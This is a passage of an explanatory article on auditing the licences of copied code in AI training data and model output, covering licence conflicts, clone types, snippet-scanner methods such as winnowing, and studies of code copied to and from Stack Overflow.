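# Tracing the licences of copied code in AI training data and model output

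## Copied code, licences and what an audit must establish

Licence tracing means finding copied source code, establishing who published it first, and checking whether the copies follow that author's licence terms. Companies have long done this before releasing software or buying another firm. Coding models learn from large collections of public code and can reproduce passages of it, so researchers now apply the same methods to the models' training data and output.

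In an invented case, Mara writes a 20-line Python function that converts a time such as 1:30:00 into seconds. She publishes it under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires anyone who distributes a program built on her code to release that program under the GPL too. Jonas pastes the function into an answer on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, without Mara's name or licence. Lin copies it into a project under the MIT License, which allows almost any reuse. A company then adds Lin's project to a training corpus, the code and text from which a model learns. The model later produces the function, almost unchanged, for a user who asked about time formats.

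Stack Overflow places answers under a Creative Commons licence, which Jonas had no right to grant for Mara's work, and the MIT licence on Lin's file now appears to cover a function that Lin does not own. Republishing code under a licence its owner did not grant is called licence laundering, whether or not anyone intends it.

### What each licence asks

If public code has no licence, its author keeps all rights and nobody else may reproduce, distribute or build on it, according to GitHub's *Licensing a repository*. *No License*, a page in the licensing guide that GitHub created, adds that anyone who publishes in a public GitHub repository has agreed to let others view and fork it (copy it within the site). That agreement gives no general permission to use, change or share the code. Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026), in *Ensuring Open Source Integrity*, found no licence in 46% of the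 roughly 572,000 open-source projects they sampled, though their method could miss a licence that appears only in a README or a source file.

A licence grants permission on conditions, and the common licences fall into families according to what those conditions are.

| Family | Examples | What someone who distributes a copy must do |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | MIT, BSD, Apache 2.0 | Keep the copyright notice and the licence text |
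| Weak copyleft | LGPL, Mozilla Public License | Keep the notices and release changes to the licensed library or files on the same terms; the surrounding program may carry other terms |
| Copyleft | GPL | Keep the notices, supply the source code and put the whole derived work under the same licence |
| Creative Commons share-alike | CC BY-SA 4.0 | Credit the author, link to the licence, say what changed and share adaptations alike |

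Under the definitions in the same guide's *Appendix*, the copyleft duties to disclose source and keep the same licence arise when someone distributes the material, so a firm that runs modified GPL code only on its own machines does not have to give anyone a copy. Creative Commons wrote its share-alike licence, *Attribution-ShareAlike 4.0 International*, for creative works in general, and the licence has no terms on supplying source code. Adaptations may carry a later version of the licence or one that Creative Commons lists as compatible, according to its *ShareAlike interpretation*.

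It is less clear whether these conditions apply to a snippet, a fragment smaller than a file. *The MIT License* (Open Source Initiative) requires the notice in "all copies or substantial portions of the Software". The *GNU General Public License version 3* (Free Software Foundation, 2007) counts copying part of a work as modifying it, if the copying requires copyright permission. EU law gives the owner the exclusive right to reproduce a program "in part or in whole", as quoted in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2008)23*. None of these texts sets a minimum number of lines. In *Snippets and Stack Overflow*, the licensing lawyer Heather Meeker observes that many snippets may be too short for copyright to protect, but that lawyers find it hard to conclude this with confidence. Code audits usually find a handful of snippets, and companies buying software often want them removed, which takes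 engineering time even though the legal risk is small.

### Licence conflict and unattributed reuse

A licence conflict exists when nobody can satisfy both the terms of the copied code and the terms of the project that receives it. Lin has a conflict because the MIT file states that recipients may put the project's code into closed commercial programs, and Mara's licence forbids that for her function. The direction of copying matters, because the terms would have been compatible if Mara had copied an MIT function into her GPL project. Jahanshahi and colleagues use a matrix to rate copying from each licence family into each other one, with copyleft into permissive as high risk and permissive into copyleft as no issue.

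Licence families are a coarse guide, however. In *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source*, He, Mockus and colleagues (2026) confirmed two conflicts that the matrix would pass. The forum software Discourse ships an Apache 2.0 file inside a repository under GPL version 2, which the matrix would treat as permissive into copyleft. CodeLite took GPL version 3 source into a GPL version 2 codebase, which the matrix would treat as copyleft into copyleft. An auditor therefore has to compare the exact licences, including their version numbers.

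Copying code without attribution is a separate fault from combining incompatible licences, and it can occur even when the licences are compatible. If Mara had chosen the MIT licence, her function could be included in Lin's MIT project, but Lin's copy would still break the licence because Jonas had dropped the notice and Lin never restored it. A study that counts only incompatible pairs of licences would miss this breach.

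In the US, this kind of omission can be copyright infringement. In the Federal Circuit's *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), Robert Jacobsen managed a project that published free software for programming the decoder chips in model trains. Matthew Katzer's company admitted that it had copied parts of that software into a commercial product. The product's files lacked the authors' names, the copyright notices, the reference to the licence, the original source and any description of the changes. A lower court had held that this might be a breach of contract but could not be copyright infringement. The appeal court disagreed because the licence granted its rights "provided that" users met its terms, which made those terms conditions of the permission. A copier who ignores such conditions acts outside the licence, and the owner can sue for infringement. A US statute also protects copyright management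 information, meaning the names, notices and terms attached to a work, and programmers have relied on it in *Doe v. GitHub*.

Missing notices are normal in AI development. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined 1,015 datasets and 4,077 models whose makers had labelled them MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD. They found that 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models lacked the full licence text. Of the models trained on datasets that included both the text and a copyright notice, only 27.59% kept the notice. The owners may well have meant every one of those labels, so these figures measure missing licence texts and notices and are little evidence of licence conflicts.

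### One function written four ways

To find copies, an auditor looks for clones, which are pieces of code that are identical or similar, whether or not one was copied from another. *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, 2025) describes the four types that researchers usually distinguish. The core of Mara's function, without its error checks, is short enough to illustrate all four.

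```python
# Original
def seconds(text):
    total = 0
    for part in text.split(":"):
        total = total * 60 + int(part)
    return total

# Type 1: only layout and comments differ
def seconds(text):
    total = 0    # running sum

    for part in text.split(":"):
        total = total * 60 + int(part)
    return total

# Type 2: new names
def to_secs(clock):
    acc = 0
    for field in clock.split(":"):
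        acc = acc * 60 + int(field)
    return acc

# Type 3: statements added or changed
def to_secs(clock):
    if not clock:
        return None
    acc = 0
    for field in clock.strip().split(":"):
        acc = acc * 60 + int(field)
    return acc

# Type 4: same result, different code
def to_secs(clock):
    fields = reversed(clock.split(":"))
    return sum(int(f) * 60 ** i for i, f in enumerate(fields))
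```

The border between types 3 and 4 is vague because the usual definitions don't limit how many statements can change in a type 3 clone. Researchers often use bands of similarity instead. *Detecting Essence Code Clones via Information Theoretic Analysis* (2025) describes a scheme in which pairs with a similarity from 0.7 up to 0.9 are strongly type 3, and pairs below 0.5 form a mixed class of weak type 3 and type 4. The paper sets the minimum size of a recognisable clone at six lines or 50 tokens, where a token is a single name, number or symbol. The original above is too short by either measure, with five lines and 31 tokens, but Mara's full 20 lines would qualify.

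Similarity is weaker evidence of copying in Type 4 clones than in any other type. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul quote a 1993 definition under which the author of such a clone may not know that the other function exists. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Computer Programs* page, copyright protects a program's expression but not its ideas, logic or algorithms. Someone who works out alone how to convert clock times therefore has no obligation to Mara.

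Claims that tools can detect type 4 clones automatically also require caution. Many researchers have tested their detectors on BigCloneBench, a collection of millions of Java method pairs. Its human judges decided only whether a single method contained a given task, such as copying a file. Its makers then paired methods that shared a task, even if the task was only a small part of each. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul checked a sample of 406 pairs from the mixed class and estimated that 93.9% of the pairs in that class do not have the same main function. A high score on those pairs is therefore poor evidence that a detector recognises equivalent code.

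### Why a list of dependencies is not enough

Software-composition analysis lists a program's third-party code and the licences on it. It often begins with the project's manifest, the file in which developers declare the outside packages their program needs. Each declared package has a name and a version, which a tool can use to look up its licence. Pasting code into a program adds no entry to the manifest. *Beyond Dependencies* (2024), by Jahanshahi, Reid and Mockus, says that copying is common in open-source development but that the infrastructure to support it appears to be missing altogether.

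Jahanshahi and colleagues examined 57,341 pairs of projects that shared at least ten identical files and had a risky combination of licences. They searched the code for import statements that would reveal a declared link between the two projects, and found such statements in only 2.43% of the pairs. Undeclared copying can also hide security flaws. A study by He and colleagues describes a flaw in code that the PointCloudLibrary project had copied from the compression library zlib. The flaw stayed unrepaired for nearly nine years because no scanner could connect the copy to the published warning.

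Both teams detected copying by looking for whole files with identical content. This goes well beyond reading manifests, but it would still miss Lin's copy, because she pasted Mara's function into a file of her own. Only snippet-level analysis, which compares parts of files, usually using compact fingerprints, can find that copy.

### The four questions

Finding the function is only the start. Every audit has to answer four questions:

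1. Is there a match between this code and some other code?
2. Did someone copy it, or are the two alike for another reason?
3. Who published it first?
4. On what terms, and does the copy keep to them?

Even an exact match does not prove copying. He et al. collected 690,500 events in which a file appeared in a project after the same content had existed elsewhere. They attributed 28.9% of these to coincidence or to tools that generate identical files for everyone. A language model assigned the labels and agreed with human coders on 82.4% of a test sample, so the share is approximate. Coincidence is more likely with short snippets, because there are few sensible ways to write a five-line loop. A shared spelling mistake or unusual variable name is better evidence of copying than shared logic.

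To establish who first published a piece of code, an auditor must reconstruct its provenance, the history of who published it, where, when and on what terms. Copiers seldom record the origin. Only 4.25% of the copying events that He and colleagues studied left a pointer to it, and for small pieces of logic and algorithms the share was 2.2%. The archive they used tends to point to the nearest copy, often a mirror or a fork, so they ranked the candidate projects by a score. A project scores higher if it is older, more popular or more active, if its owner's name resembles the author's, or if it appears on a list of known original sources. One of the team checked 502 results by hand and found 89.5% correct. In nearly half of the errors, the true source was missing from the archive. The popularity term is another weakness. If Lin's project is famous and Mara's is obscure, it raises Lin's project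 in the ranking, and only the other terms can correct this. An auditor who stops at Lin's project will report the function as MIT code.

Answering the last question eliminates most of the apparent violations. By comparing the licences of whole projects, He and colleagues found 41,777 candidate conflicts. They then checked the licence of the copied file itself in the 326 cases where the receiving project was most popular, and confirmed 39 conflicts, or 12%. In 98 of the rejected cases, both projects had included the same third-party component, and in 43 the code had been copied in the opposite direction. Larger headline figures deserve the same caution. Jahanshahi and colleagues rate 82 million project pairs as high risk, 39% of those sharing ten or more files, but in 35 million of the high-risk pairs neither project has a licence. Auditors can use such figures to decide where to look.

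### Auditing a corpus and auditing output

Someone who audits a training corpus has the files, often with their paths and project names, and can compare them with an archive of public code. The audit could show that Mara's function is in the corpus and how it got there. If the company collected only permissively licensed projects, the function would have come in through Lin's MIT-licensed file. The audit could not show whether the model will ever reproduce the function.

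An auditor of model output starts with code that has no path, date or author, and must search elsewhere for a match. Twenty lines identical to Mara's, including the odd names, would be strong evidence that the model learned them from some copy. The auditor could not tell from the text alone whether that copy was Mara's repository, Jonas's answer or Lin's project, and if the company keeps its corpus secret, nobody outside can check. Finding no match proves even less, because it covers only the prompts the auditor tried and the code the auditor could search.

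Training on licensed code and distributing a model's output also raise different legal questions. US developers who train on licensed code often rely on fair use, an exception to copyright that courts apply case by case. Jewitt and colleagues point to two 2025 rulings that came out differently, *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. A user who ships the function the model produced is distributing code. If that code is long and original enough for copyright to protect, a ruling that the training was fair use would not by itself release the user from the GPL.

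## How a snippet scanner finds the source of copied code

A snippet scanner compares parts of files with an index of published code and reports where each match appeared and under which licence. SCANOSS is a good example because its specification and source code are public. Commercial scanners can be harder to examine. For example, Black Duck's *About snippet matching* outlines a similar method, but many of the details are proprietary.

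Suppose an auditor scans Lin's project. The SCANOSS client on the auditor's machine turns each file into a fingerprint made of hashes, which are numbers computed from pieces of text. Identical pieces always give the same number. According to SCANOSS, the client sends these numbers to the index and keeps the source code private.

### Turning code into fingerprints

The client first normalises the code, removing differences that should not affect a match. SCANOSS's *Source Code Fingerprinting with Winnowing* removes everything except letters and digits, so changing the spacing or punctuation can't hide a copy. Its worked example also converts capitals to lower case. Variable names and the words in comments are kept.

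The client then hashes every run of *k* consecutive characters, starting with characters 1 to *k*, then 2 to *k* + 1, and so on. (Some other tools count tokens instead of characters.) Storing all these hashes would make the index larger than the code itself, so the client has to select a few. It uses winnowing, a method that Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, in *Winnowing* (2003), designed for finding partial copies of documents:

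1. Slide a window along the list of hashes, one position at a time, so that it always covers *w* consecutive hashes.
2. Select the smallest hash in each window. If there is a tie, take the one furthest to the right.
3. Store each selected hash once, together with its position in the file.

Neighbouring windows often have the same smallest hash, so the method selects only about 2/(*w* + 1) of the hashes on random data. Simpler rules save as much space but miss copies. If a program kept every tenth hash, one extra character at the top of a file would shift every later position. Another rule keeps only hashes divisible by a chosen number, which can leave long gaps. When Schleimer and colleagues tried this on 500,000 web pages, they found a stretch of more than 29,900 characters with no selected hash.

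The example below compares a line from Mara's function with a similar line from Lin's project, using *k* = 5, *w* = 4 and invented hash values.

| | Mara's line | Lin's line |
|---|---|---|
| Code | `total = total * 60 + int(part)` | `secs = total * 60 + int(field)` |
| Normalised | `totaltotal60intpart` | `secstotal60intfield` |
| All hashes | 52 71 38 90 64 52 45 83 19 76 57 33 88 24 69 | 41 95 27 66 52 45 83 19 76 57 72 30 81 62 47 |
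| Selected hashes | 38 45 19 33 24 | 27 45 19 30 |

Both lines contain `total60int`, a run of ten characters that gives the hashes 52 45 83 19 76 57. Three windows lie completely inside that run, and 19 is the smallest hash in all three, so the method must select 19 in both lines. It also selects 45 in both lines, but only by chance, because 45 comes from windows that extend beyond the run.

In general, a run of *w* + *k* − 1 characters contains exactly *w* hashes, which fill one window. The choice within a window depends only on its hashes, so if two files share a run of this length, the method selects the same hash in both. In the example, this guarantee starts at eight characters. A shared run shorter than *k* contains no complete hash, so it can produce a match only if two different texts happen to have the same hash. For lengths in between, the result depends on the surrounding text.

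SCANOSS recommends *k* = 30 and *w* = 64. With these values, two files that share a run of at least 93 characters always share a hash, and the scanner ignores shared runs shorter than 30. According to the SCANOSS specification, a *k* of 4 would make the word `else` match everywhere, while a large *k* makes edited copies harder to find. Schleimer and colleagues report from informal tests that most matches are real copying at the right *k*, but many are obviously false at a slightly smaller *k*.

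One shared hash is still weak evidence in a large index. SCANOSS uses 32-bit hashes, which have about 4.3 billion possible values, so unrelated pieces of code will sometimes share a hash. The engine's manual, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *SCANOSS Open Source Inventory Engine*, lists default minimums of three shared hashes and ten matching lines, with gaps of up to five lines allowed. By the same reasoning as the guarantee, three shared hashes are certain only when a shared run reaches 3 × 64 + 30 − 1 = 221 characters.

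The five-line core of Mara's function has only 68 characters after normalisation, so SCANOSS could easily miss it. Her full 20 lines would have about 270 at the same average length, so an exact copy would be long enough to detect. But the method fails when the names are changed. The type 2 version of the core, which differs only in its names, shares no run of characters with the original longer than the six letters of `return`.

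### Matching renamed and edited code

AboutCode's *Content Chunking and Fingerprint design for Approximate search* describes another open design. It splits code into tokens and combines hashes of five-token runs into fingerprints that can match approximately. At first, it also kept the original names in the code. In AboutCode's *Testing for approximate search mechanics*, the developers tried it on ChatGPT's answers to ten programming problems, and it missed copies with similar logic but different variable names and comments. They planned to replace each name with a general symbol before hashing.

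*SourcererCC* (Sajnani, Saini and colleagues, 2015) instead ignores the order of the code. It treats a function as a bag of tokens, counting names, keywords and values but not operators. Two functions match if the tokens they share make up at least 70% of the larger function's tokens.

By this count, the core of Mara's function has 18 tokens, so a version of the same size must share at least 13. The type 2 version shares only nine, so SourcererCC would miss it. If a copier instead kept Mara's names and added only the two checks from the type 3 example, the new version would have 24 tokens and would need to share at least 17 with hers. It contains all 18 of hers, so SourcererCC would report it.

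SourcererCC is fast because it indexes only the rarest tokens in each function. If two 18-token functions share at least 13 tokens, and both lists of tokens are sorted in the same order, then the first six tokens of each list must have at least one in common. SourcererCC sorts the rarest tokens first and compares two functions only if they share a token in this first part of the list. It searched 250 million lines of Java in four and a half days on one ordinary workstation.

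On BigCloneBench, the collection of Java method pairs, SourcererCC found all the type 1 clones and 98% of type 2. It found 93% of the type 3 pairs that were at least 90% similar, 61% of those between 70% and 90%, and 5% of those between 50% and 70%. Copies between different projects matter most for licence audits, and for these the figure for the 70% to 90% range fell from 61% to 48%. Sajnani and colleagues suggest that names differ more often between projects. SourcererCC found none of the pairs below 50%, but Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul showed that most of those were probably never equivalent code.

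JPlag, a detector for student plagiarism, compares the order of program elements. It turns each program into a list such as "method start, variable, loop start", leaving out names, data types and values. It then applies Greedy String Tiling, which *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (2026) describes as a search for the longest matching runs. The algorithm marks the longest run that both programs contain, then the longest in what remains, and stops when every remaining shared run is below a minimum length. The similarity score is the share of the program that the marked runs cover.

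Renaming does not affect this score, but small structural changes can lower it sharply. In *Same Same But Different*, Maisch, Schmid and colleagues (2025) give the example of a short program that prints square roots. They replaced its `for` loop with a `while` loop and moved an addition into the print statement. The output stayed the same, but the edits interrupted every matching run before it reached the minimum of three elements, so the similarity fell to 0%. Their own tool rewrites such variants into a common form before comparing them. In tests on 1,037 student programs and 540 disguised ones, it improved detection considerably, though programs disguised by an AI model remained difficult to detect.

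JPlag is poorly suited to snippets. *Clustering MOOC Programming Solutions to Diversify Their Presentation to Students* (2024) reports that JPlag skipped Python solutions with fewer than 12 tokens and could process every solution for only 5.3% of the tasks on a course platform. JPlag compares programs that someone has already collected, so an auditor needs a suspected source before using it.

| | SCANOSS | SourcererCC | JPlag |
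|---|---|---|---|
| What must match | Runs of characters | Enough of a function's tokens, in any order | Runs of program elements |
| Every name changed (type 2) | Usually missed | Missed if names make up much of the function | Found if long enough |
| Statements added or changed (type 3) | Found if long stretches stay intact | Found if enough tokens stay the same | Missed if edits break up every run |
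| Same result, different code (type 4) | Usually missed | Usually missed | Usually missed |

### When matching code was not copied

Some matches that a scanner reports are not clones. Three experts checked 390 pairs that SourcererCC had reported and accepted 355 (91%) as clones. Many of the other 35 were functions that used the same programming interface, or unit tests with similar lists of checks. Some of the 355 clones may have been written independently rather than copied.

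Standard data causes the same problem. When AboutCode tested its search on AI-generated programs, some matches rested on a table of terminal colour codes. These codes are fixed (black is always 30 and red is always 31), so many packages contain the same table. Generated code also causes such matches, as do licence notices, because the same paragraphs appear in thousands of files.

One remedy is to fingerprint known boilerplate separately and discard any match to it. Schleimer and colleagues do this in MOSS, their plagiarism-detection service, for code a teacher has handed out to the whole class. AboutCode suggests leaving common fragments out of the index or giving more weight to rare ones. But a filter based on frequency might also remove Mara's function if thousands of projects had copied it, because it would look just like a standard idiom.

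Reviewing the remaining matches takes people and money. AboutCode's *Importance of snippet matching for software provenance analysis* describes this as the main cost that companies underestimate, and the cost grows as more copies of popular packages appear on GitHub. AboutCode develops scanning tools, so it has direct experience of the problem but is not a neutral judge of competing products.

### Choosing an origin

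The SCANOSS engine first checks whether a file matches an entire published package, then whether it matches a known file, and compares snippets only if both checks fail. A snippet often matches several projects. According to SCANOSS's documentation, the engine gives priority to projects the user has declared, or to the last project it detected if the client passes that on as a hint. Otherwise, it selects the oldest matching component in its index.

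For Mara's function, this rule works only if her repository is in the index with an earlier date than Lin's. If her repository is missing, the oldest match could be Lin's project, and the scanner could not tell that an earlier source existed. Delays in marking releases can also put projects in the wrong order, so scanners that rely on dates sometimes reject the true source (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Effective Construction of Feature Database of Fingerprinting Functions for Code-Clone SCA*).

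NLnet's *Code Genetics* page, which describes an AboutCode project to identify code origins, mentions several known cases in which people forked a project and changed its licence. In such cases, misidentifying the code's origin also means misidentifying its licence. The page concludes that establishing provenance still requires extensive human review.

### Reading the licence

Licence information can appear in each file or once for the whole repository. The clearest form is an SPDX tag, a line that gives the licence's standard short name. For example, a source file in the scanner Provenant has the line `SPDX-License-Identifier: Apache-2.0` near the top. Many files have no such line, so a tool must also recognise ordinary notices and full licence texts.

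ScanCode, an open-source tool from AboutCode, reports the licence and any copyright notices it detects in each file. Jewitt and colleagues used it in their audit of AI datasets and models. They searched for files with names such as LICENSE, NOTICE, COPYRIGHT and README, and ScanCode compared their wording with known licences token by token, with fallback methods for incomplete texts. They preferred ScanCode to GitHub's built-in detector, which recognises only 49 licences.

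Licence detection can still go wrong on simple notices. ScanCode's documentation describes a case in which the scanner first identified a one-line GPL version 2 notice as MIT, and a separate analysis step suggested the correction. *CodeGenLink* (2025) reports that its tool, which searches the web for the source of generated code, often picked up the licence for a web page's text when the code on the page had a different one.

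A detector can also read a notice correctly and still get the licence of copied code wrong. ScanCode would correctly report Lin's repository as MIT, but finding out that Mara's function is under the GPL would require correctly identifying the function's origin.

The scanner then lists its matches for a person to review. SCANOSS can export them in standard inventory formats such as CycloneDX. ORT's *The snippet choice feature* covers cases where a scanner lists several possible sources, and distinguishes matches to a whole snippet from matches to part of one.

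### How accurate scanners are in practice

Zhu and colleagues tested how much the index affects a scanner's results. Their method hashes whole C functions after replacing the names, so it finds renamed copies but not functions with changed statements. They identified 3,386 outside libraries in 1,663 repositories that had folders named `third_party` or similar. They then ran the method with two different indexes.

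| | Popular projects only | Wider selection |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories in the index | 12,859 | 193,026 |
| Libraries found, out of 3,386 | 2,492 (73.60%) | 3,259 (96.25%) |
| Wrong reports | 528 | 649 |
| Share of reports that were correct | 82.5% | 83.39% |

The smaller index contained only repositories with more than 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Of the 894 libraries it missed, 853 came from repositories with fewer stars. A scanner may therefore find nothing because its index lacks the right project, which is a serious risk for obscure authors like Mara.

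The larger index also added more families of related projects that share code, which caused 102 of the 649 reports counted as wrong. Another 37 were correct, but the researchers' list had missed those libraries. The test is easier than most snippet audits because developers had kept each library together in a labelled folder, which gives far more clues than a single function pasted into an existing file.

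*JC-Finder* (2025) tested a scanner that compares whole Java classes. Across many GitHub projects, it found 26.20% more third-party libraries than a check of package managers alone. This supports the case for searching the code itself, although whole copied classes are easier to detect than a few copied lines.

AboutCode's *Testing for live approximate search of GenAI code* tests a scanner on model output. AboutCode indexed the 50,000 npm packages that other JavaScript projects most often depend on. It then asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, for 100 programs, each similar to a named package, and the scanner matched 30 of them to existing code. In one case, the copied code came from a different package than the one named in the prompt. The 30% doesn't measure the scanner's accuracy, because nobody knows how many of the other 70 programs also contained copied code. It also doesn't show how often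 models copy in normal use, because the prompts asked for imitation.

### How errors multiply across an audit

To report the right licence, a scanner must correctly identify the match, the origin and the licence text. The following calculation is for an invented scanner that reports 1,000 matches. The first two rates are close to measured ones, and the third is a guess. Zhu and colleagues found that about 83% of reports were correct, and He and colleagues identified the right origin in 89.5% of the results they checked.

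| Step | Correct at this step | Matches still correct |
|---|---|---|
| The code was really copied | 80% | 800 |
| The scanner names the right origin | 90% of those | 720 |
| It reads that origin's licence correctly | 95% of those | 684 |

The scanner gets every step right for 1,000 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 684 matches. The other 316 matches in the report, almost a third, have at least one error, although each step is at least 80% accurate.

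The result is worse for a rare licence. Suppose 40 of the 800 real copies came from GPL projects. At the same rates, the scanner correctly labels about 34 of them and gives the other six a different licence. The remaining matches contain about 310 errors. If 38 of these errors produce a GPL label, the report will list 72 GPL copies, fewer than half of which will have come from GPL projects.

Multiplying the rates this way is valid only if each rate applies to the matches that passed the previous step. In real audits, errors often occur together, for example when a scanner picks a famous fork whose owner changed the licence. They can also cancel out, because a wrong origin may have the same licence as the right one. An auditor could remove the 38 false alarms by checking all 72 GPL matches by hand, but the six mislabelled GPL copies would remain among the other 928 matches.

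## Studies of code copied to and from Stack Overflow

Three studies from 2017 and 2018 searched real Java code for the two kinds of copying in Mara's example, where a function was copied from a project into a Stack Overflow answer and then from the answer into another project. The studies were possible because Stack Overflow (2009) had begun publishing its public posts as a downloadable database.

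### The licence on an answer

Everyone who posts on Stack Overflow licenses the post under CC BY-SA, the Creative Commons share-alike licence. The site stressed the duty to credit authors in Stack Overflow's *Attribution Required* (2009), after other websites had republished its content in ways it found "semi-scammy". The version of the licence depends on the date of the post, as *UQ* (2025), a paper that tests language models on unsolved questions from the site's network, sets out:

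| Date of the post | Licence |
|---|---|
| Before 8 April 2011 | CC BY-SA 2.5 |
| 8 April 2011 to 1 May 2018 | CC BY-SA 3.0 |
| From 2 May 2018 | CC BY-SA 4.0 |

All three studies treat the posts they examined as version 3.0, although some of the most copied answers are old enough for version 2.5.

Share-alike terms are poorly suited to code. Baltes and Diehl (2018), in *Usage and Attribution of Stack Overflow Code Snippets in GitHub Projects*, point out that Creative Commons accepted no software licences for adaptations of version 3.0 material. Creative Commons itself advises against using its licences for software. The only route is indirect, from version 3.0 to version 4.0 and then to GPL version 3, and it doesn't help MIT or Apache projects. If Jonas had written the function himself, and it was original enough for copyright to protect, Lin's MIT project would have a licence conflict even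 if she credited him perfectly.

In December 2015, Stack Overflow tried to fix this by proposing the MIT licence for code in new posts, with credit due only on request. Users objected, so the company changed the plan to require credit in every case. After further argument, it postponed the change in January 2016, and it had made no new proposal by July 2018. Meeker regrets the failure and argues that discussion sites should apply permissive terms to small code examples by default, because most contributors probably don't care enough about their copyright in a snippet to enforce conditions on it.

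### 399 Android apps

In *Stack Overflow*, An, Mlouki and colleagues (2017) compared posts on the site with the code of 399 open-source Android apps. They chose these apps because their earlier study of 857 apps had found that these 399 contained files that resembled other files but had different licences, and they wanted to know whether Stack Overflow had played a part. Because the apps were not chosen at random, the paper's counts are a poor guide to Android apps in general.

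The researchers extracted 2.1 million snippets of at least ten lines from posts about Java and Android. They used NiCad, a clone detector, to compare these with 79,222 files from the apps, and checked the matches by hand. They then compared the dates of the post and the app's matching code, and counted the newer one as the probable copy.

By this rule, 62 apps contained 232 snippets that apparently came from posts. None of the files containing them had a CC BY-SA licence or a link to the post. For two apps, the poster's name also appeared among the contributors, which left 60 apps at risk of a licence violation. In the other direction, 1,226 posts contained code that matched 68 apps. Five of these posts stated the original licence and two came from people who had contributed to the app, which left 1,219 posts at risk.

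The paper's total of 1,279 potential violations mixes two units, 60 apps and 1,219 posts, and 95% of it concerns code that may have been copied from apps to Stack Overflow. Some of those posts may be unrelated to the apps. The 112 posts with the longest matches (over 50 lines) were all questions, and 94 of them were about the navigation drawer, Android's standard menu panel. The people asking may have started from the same published example as the apps' developers. An and colleagues accept that either the people posting or the app developers could have copied the code from elsewhere.

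The study also gives only weak evidence that Stack Overflow caused the licence problems in these apps. For each of the 232 snippets, the researchers measured how much of the doubtfully licensed code the snippet covered. The 88 snippets with some overlap covered a median of 2.25% of the lines, and only two covered more than half.

The researchers also found 126 snippets that, like Mara's function, appeared first in one app, then on Stack Overflow and later in a second app. The median time between appearances in the two apps was 490 days. In 12 cases, the files in the two apps had different licences. The researchers call this code laundering, but the second app's developers could have copied the code directly from the first app.

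### From 2,289 candidates to 153 copies

Ragkhitwetsagul, Krinke and colleagues (2018), in *Toxic Code Snippets on Stack Overflow*, show most clearly how much a list of matches can shrink under review. They took 72,365 Java snippets from answers that the asker had accepted, using posts up to January 2016, and compared them with 111 projects from the Qualitas corpus, a standard research collection. They chose a 2013 release of the corpus so that people would have had over two years to copy code from the projects to the site.

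To choose a minimum length, they ran the detectors at six, ten and fifteen lines and inspected 382 pairs each time. They chose ten lines because that sample had the most non-trivial clones, with 102 compared to 34 at six lines and 83 at fifteen.

Two detectors then searched for copies. Simian, which compares lines of text, reported 721 pairs, and SourcererCC, which compares whole functions, reported 1,678. Partly because of this difference, only 110 pairs appeared in both lists. Merging the lists gave 721 + 1,678 − 110 = 2,289 candidates.

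Two researchers classified every candidate pair separately and then compared their results. They disagreed about whether 338 of the pairs were clones, and about how another 270 had come about. In 145 of those 270, one researcher found evidence of copying that the other missed. The pairs also contained many duplicates, because projects copy code internally and a single snippet can match several places. The table gives the final decisions before and after the researchers merged these duplicates.

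| Decision | All pairs | Duplicates merged |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from one of the 111 projects to Stack Overflow | 247 | 153 |
| Copied to Stack Overflow from some other source | 197 | 109 |
| Copied from Stack Overflow to a project | 1 | 1 |
| Very similar, but no evidence of copying | 107 | 65 |
| Boilerplate | 1,495 | 216 |
| Alike because both follow the same interface or parent class | 16 | 9 |
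| Not clones | 226 | 53 |
| Total | 2,289 | 606 |

The reviewers traced 247 of the 2,289 candidate pairs (11%) to a specific project in the corpus. With duplicates removed, they traced 153 of 606 (25%). The paper's abstract gives 2,289 candidates and 153 confirmed copies, but the 7% rate these figures imply is misleading because only the first includes duplicates.

Boilerplate was the main cause of this fall, making up 65% of all pairs. Most of it consisted of `equals` methods, which test whether two objects are the same and which Java programmers write to a fixed pattern. Detector errors explain little of the fall, since about 90% of the candidates were real clones, close to the 91% that experts accepted when Sajnani and colleagues tested SourcererCC. A detector can therefore be right about similarity in about 90% of cases even when only one match in nine leads to a known source.

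In an audit, a scanner that had indexed only the 111 projects would name the wrong origin for the 109 copies from other sources. Of these, 63 came from the source code of the Java Development Kit, and others came from websites, books and projects outside the corpus.

### What the 214 licence problems were

Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues next compared the licences of the original files with those on the posts and reported 214 snippets that could violate the original terms. In 213 of these, the post had no licence statement. In the remaining case, a developer of the charting library JFreeChart had posted code from the project under a different licence.

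In 77 of the cases with a missing statement, the original licence was Apache 2.0 or BSD, which would have allowed the copying if the notices had stayed with the code, so these are mainly cases of unattributed reuse. In 68 cases, the original was under the GPL or the AGPL, a variant for software that people use over a network. Neither lets a copier relicense the code under CC BY-SA, so these posts could involve a licence conflict as well as a missing notice. The reviewers had found no evidence of copying in 50 of the 214 cases.

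The count also leaves out 31 cases in which neither the original nor the post had a licence. The researchers classed these as compatible and safe to reuse, but code without a licence gives nobody permission to copy it, so these cases could be as serious as the others. The researchers also misidentified Stack Overflow's licence as CC BY-NC-SA, which bans commercial use.

The researchers then searched 130,719 Java projects on GitHub for the 214 snippets. Their detector found 7,112 matches in 2,427 projects outside the original corpus, and the GitHub code had the same licence as the original in only 995 of the matches. The researchers did not classify these matches by hand, unlike the earlier 2,289. A match also does not show that the code passed through Stack Overflow.

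A smaller search in the same study suggests that much of the matching code did not come from Stack Overflow. The researchers searched GitHub for snippets that had become outdated on Stack Overflow, and inspected the results. Of 47 exact copies, 32 were very likely parts of whole files taken from the original project, because they still had its licence header and documentation. Two linked to Stack Overflow, and 13 had no indication of where they came from. The 7,112 matches therefore show how widely the same code circulates, but not how much of it people copied from Stack Overflow.

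### How often programmers credit an answer

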